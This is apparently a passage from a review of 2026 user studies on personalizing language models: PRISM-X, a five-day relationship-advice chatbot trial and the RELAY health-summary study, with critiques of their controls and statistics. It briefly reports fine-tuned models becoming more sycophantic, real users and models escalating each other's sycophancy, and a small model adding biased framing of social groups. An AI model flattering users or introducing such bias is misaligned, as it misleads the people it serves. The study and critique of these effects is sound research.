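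Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did ask the users. In 2023, the PRISM project collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people, along with their demographics and their own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- **Unmodified:** Llama 3.1 8B with no user information.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO on all the PRISM participants' preferences.
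- **Personalized fine-tuning:** a model trained on the same preferences, with ten soft tokens for each user.
- **Prompting:** Llama 8B or 70B, with either the user's demographics in the prompt or a fuller profile that included a summary by GPT-4o.

Each participant wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four responses, and talked to all four models for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and made a hypothetical bid of up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. They did this for four topics. The table shows ratings and bids as differences from the unmodified model's.

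| Model | First choice | Rating | Weekly bid | Length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's preferences. The personalized model's rating was only 1.5 points above the pooled model's, about a quarter of its lead over the unmodified model, and the personalized and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. Huber and colleagues' control used another participant's soft tokens, but this trial had no such control, so some of the 1.5 points may not come from tailoring the model to the user.

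Kirk and colleagues conclude that putting user information in the prompt made responses worse. Model size complicates this, because participants rated the prompted 70B model 6.0 points lower than the prompted 8B one. If the two groups were equally large, adding user information lowered the 8B model's ratings by only about 0.6 points, while the prompted 70B model scored about 6.6 points below the unmodified 8B model. The trial had no 70B model without user information, so we can't tell whether the prompt or the model caused the 6.6-point gap.

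The prompted models also wrote the shortest responses, and participants preferred longer ones. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while personalized fine-tuning kept some of its advantage. But if the user information shortened the responses, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

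Kirk and colleagues print only one GPT-4o summary. It describes a man who favours concise replies and tends to reject verbose ones. But he was choosing in 2023 among replies from models with a 50-word limit. The word "concise" doesn't convey that he was judging by that standard, so a generator may shorten a reply that was already short.

Richer user information didn't clearly help either. In the regression, the fuller profiles scored 0.9 points higher than demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, a footnote gives average ratings of 59 for the fuller profiles and 52 for demographics alone.

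The trial does support storing preferences that people have stated. When participants reread their descriptions from 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. They also rated it more acceptable for a system to use what they had told it (74 on a 100-point scale) than to infer things about them (53).

Participants' ratings also have a weakness, because users can prefer responses that serve them badly. A grading model scored the fine-tuned models' responses 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher than less sycophantic ones of the same length.

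### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and description of ideal AI behaviour. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other. As an upper limit for comparison, the researchers checked how well participants' rankings matched the ratings those participants had given the same conversations.

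| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |

Averaged over all participants, the models' scores in the simulations had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human scores. However, there were only four models to compare, and the version that was given real conversations reversed the order of the top two. A simulation can also get the average right without capturing anything about individuals. Real and simulated users favoured longer responses to a similar degree, so a program that always picked the longest response might also have ranked the fine-tuned models highest.

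GPT-4o's rankings depended partly on the order in which the models were listed. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model top 44.9% of the time and the last-listed one 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring any one model on average, but the bias still distorts each simulated user's ranking.

The conversations differed too. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while simulated ones more often discussed topics such as universal basic income and remote work. Simulated users also repeated details from their profiles far more often, scoring 3.6 out of 10 for this against 1.4 for real users. This probably makes personalization look easier than it is, because the model being tested is given information that a real user wouldn't have mentioned.

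Testing only with simulated users would also miss a risk of long conversations. When real people talked with the model, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other, but with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic as the user became more sycophantic. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study was published, and Kirk and colleagues expect simulators trained for the purpose to do better.

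### Five days of relationship advice

PRISM-X took participants less than an hour, while *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, ran over five days. It analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The control group's chatbot had no user information. The memory group's chatbot had a summary of earlier sessions in its prompt, and the survey group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

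Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the survey profiles, with instructions to replace numbers and jargon with everyday phrases. A score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task", and "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". Gemini left out unanswered questions and was instructed not to guess sensitive attributes. The instructions were not entirely consistent, since Gemini was told to include important nuance such as scale values but also "do not keep the number". No group had a profile with the original scores, so the study didn't test whether the phrases worked better than the scores.

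Participants noticed the personalization, rating the memory chatbot 0.80 points and the survey chatbot 0.94 points more personalized than the control. But most changes in how they saw the chatbot came with repeated use and were similar in all three groups. The table gives regression estimates in points on the study's rating scales.

| Measure | Change per session | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
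| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | not significant |
| Competence | +0.14 | not significant |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | not significant |
| Depth of the conversation | +0.11 | not significant |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | −0.34 (memory) and −0.39 (survey) in the first session |

People felt closer to the chatbot each day even without personalization, and those who had it didn't find the chatbot more useful. No group went without a chatbot, so the daily changes may not all come from using one. The topics may also have contributed, since they ranged from describing a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation.

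In the first session, the memory chatbot had no memories, and its prompt differed from the control's only in its instructions. Yet willingness to take advice dropped almost as much as in the survey group, whose chatbot already had full profiles. The instructions alone could therefore explain most of the effect. They required that "very few" responses be generic and included a rule, absent from the control prompt, about matching the user's tone. Akbulut and colleagues mention the difference in prompts, but also suggest that people resisted a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon, which can't explain the drop in the memory group's first session.

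Other effects depended on the kind of user information. The number of personal disclosures in the memory group's messages grew faster, although these participants didn't report deeper conversations than the control group. The disclosure result comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the many outcomes tested, so it needs replication. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady.

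### Health summaries for lay readers

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a comprehension test, because people can enjoy an explanation without understanding it. Fifty US adults with no medical background each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three personalized summaries of other reviews. Before reading each personalized summary, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review, and a model wrote the summary with that conversation in its prompt.

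Readers scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones, a gain of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with personalization and 13 did worse. But the gain may not come from personalization. Readers could have learned the answers from the chatbot, and they always saw the personalized summaries last. The personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. A group that used the chatbot and then read a generic summary would have helped separate these causes.

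Readers also gave the personalized summaries higher ratings on all nine measures of quality, including how well the summary suited their knowledge. But these ratings barely correlated with test scores (0.08 at most). The high ratings in a trial like PRISM-X therefore don't show that people understood more.

Chan and colleagues separately compared ways of putting user information in the prompt. No participants read these summaries, so the results come from formulas and from GPT-5.2 as a judge. Profile-based prompts described the reader either as a list of attributes or as a first-person life story. Retrieval-based prompts instead included what the reader, or a similar reader, had wanted to know about similar reviews. The results for GPT-5.2 as the writer were:

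| User information in the prompt | Reading-level error (school grades) | Requested help provided | Claims supported by the review's abstract | Added explanations supported by medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 32.9% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| Profile as attributes | 3.62 | 55.4% | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| Profile as a life story | 3.52 | 52.5% | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| Same reader's past needs | 3.68 | 50.5% | 94.7% | 53.0% |
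| Similar reader's past needs | 3.72 | 50.5% | 94.7% | 53.3% |

Profiles provided more of the requested help than retrieval did, but a similar reader's past needs worked as well as the reader's own. This suggests that much of the improvement came from knowing what readers in general find hard.

Across five models and six ways of personalizing, every combination brought the summary closer to the reader's usual reading level but lowered both measures of accuracy. The accuracy problem is probably smaller than the last column suggests, because the judge checked each explanation against only five passages from the literature, and a true explanation fails if none of them supports it.

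The form of the profile also affected safety in one small model. When Qwen3 4B was given the profile as a life story, 6.5% of its summaries introduced or amplified biased framing of a social group, compared with none when it was given the profile as attributes. Neither of the two GPT models showed this problem with either form.

### Populations, tasks and a missing control

All four studies recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The PRISM-X sample was mostly white, Western and fluent in English, and Chan and colleagues' readers were probably more health-literate than the average American. The tasks were open-ended chats, relationship advice and reading about medical research. None involved a professional who, like the nurse in the example record, needs a particular kind of answer for work.

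Most of the results are averages, which can hide larger gains for some users. If a model's default style already suits 80% of users, and a profile raises ratings by 10 points for only the other 20%, the average gain is 2 points. The nurse, with an unusual combination of preferences, could be among that 20%. The prompting results in PRISM-X also come from small or old models, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the most capable ones.

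None of the trials with users isolated the effect of a text profile's content. In PRISM-X, the prompted models differed from the unmodified one in their instructions and often in size. *Tailored to you* changed the instructions along with the user information, and the readers in Chan and colleagues' trial had a conversation first. A cleaner trial would show each person three responses from the same model under the same instructions: one written with their own profile, one with another participant's profile, and one with no profile.

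If people chose the response written with their own profile over one written with another participant's 55% of the time, such a study would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this preference. Fifty readers with three summaries each would provide only 150. The PRISM-X participants completed over 2,000 trials, so a study of that size could probably detect the preference, even allowing for several trials per person.
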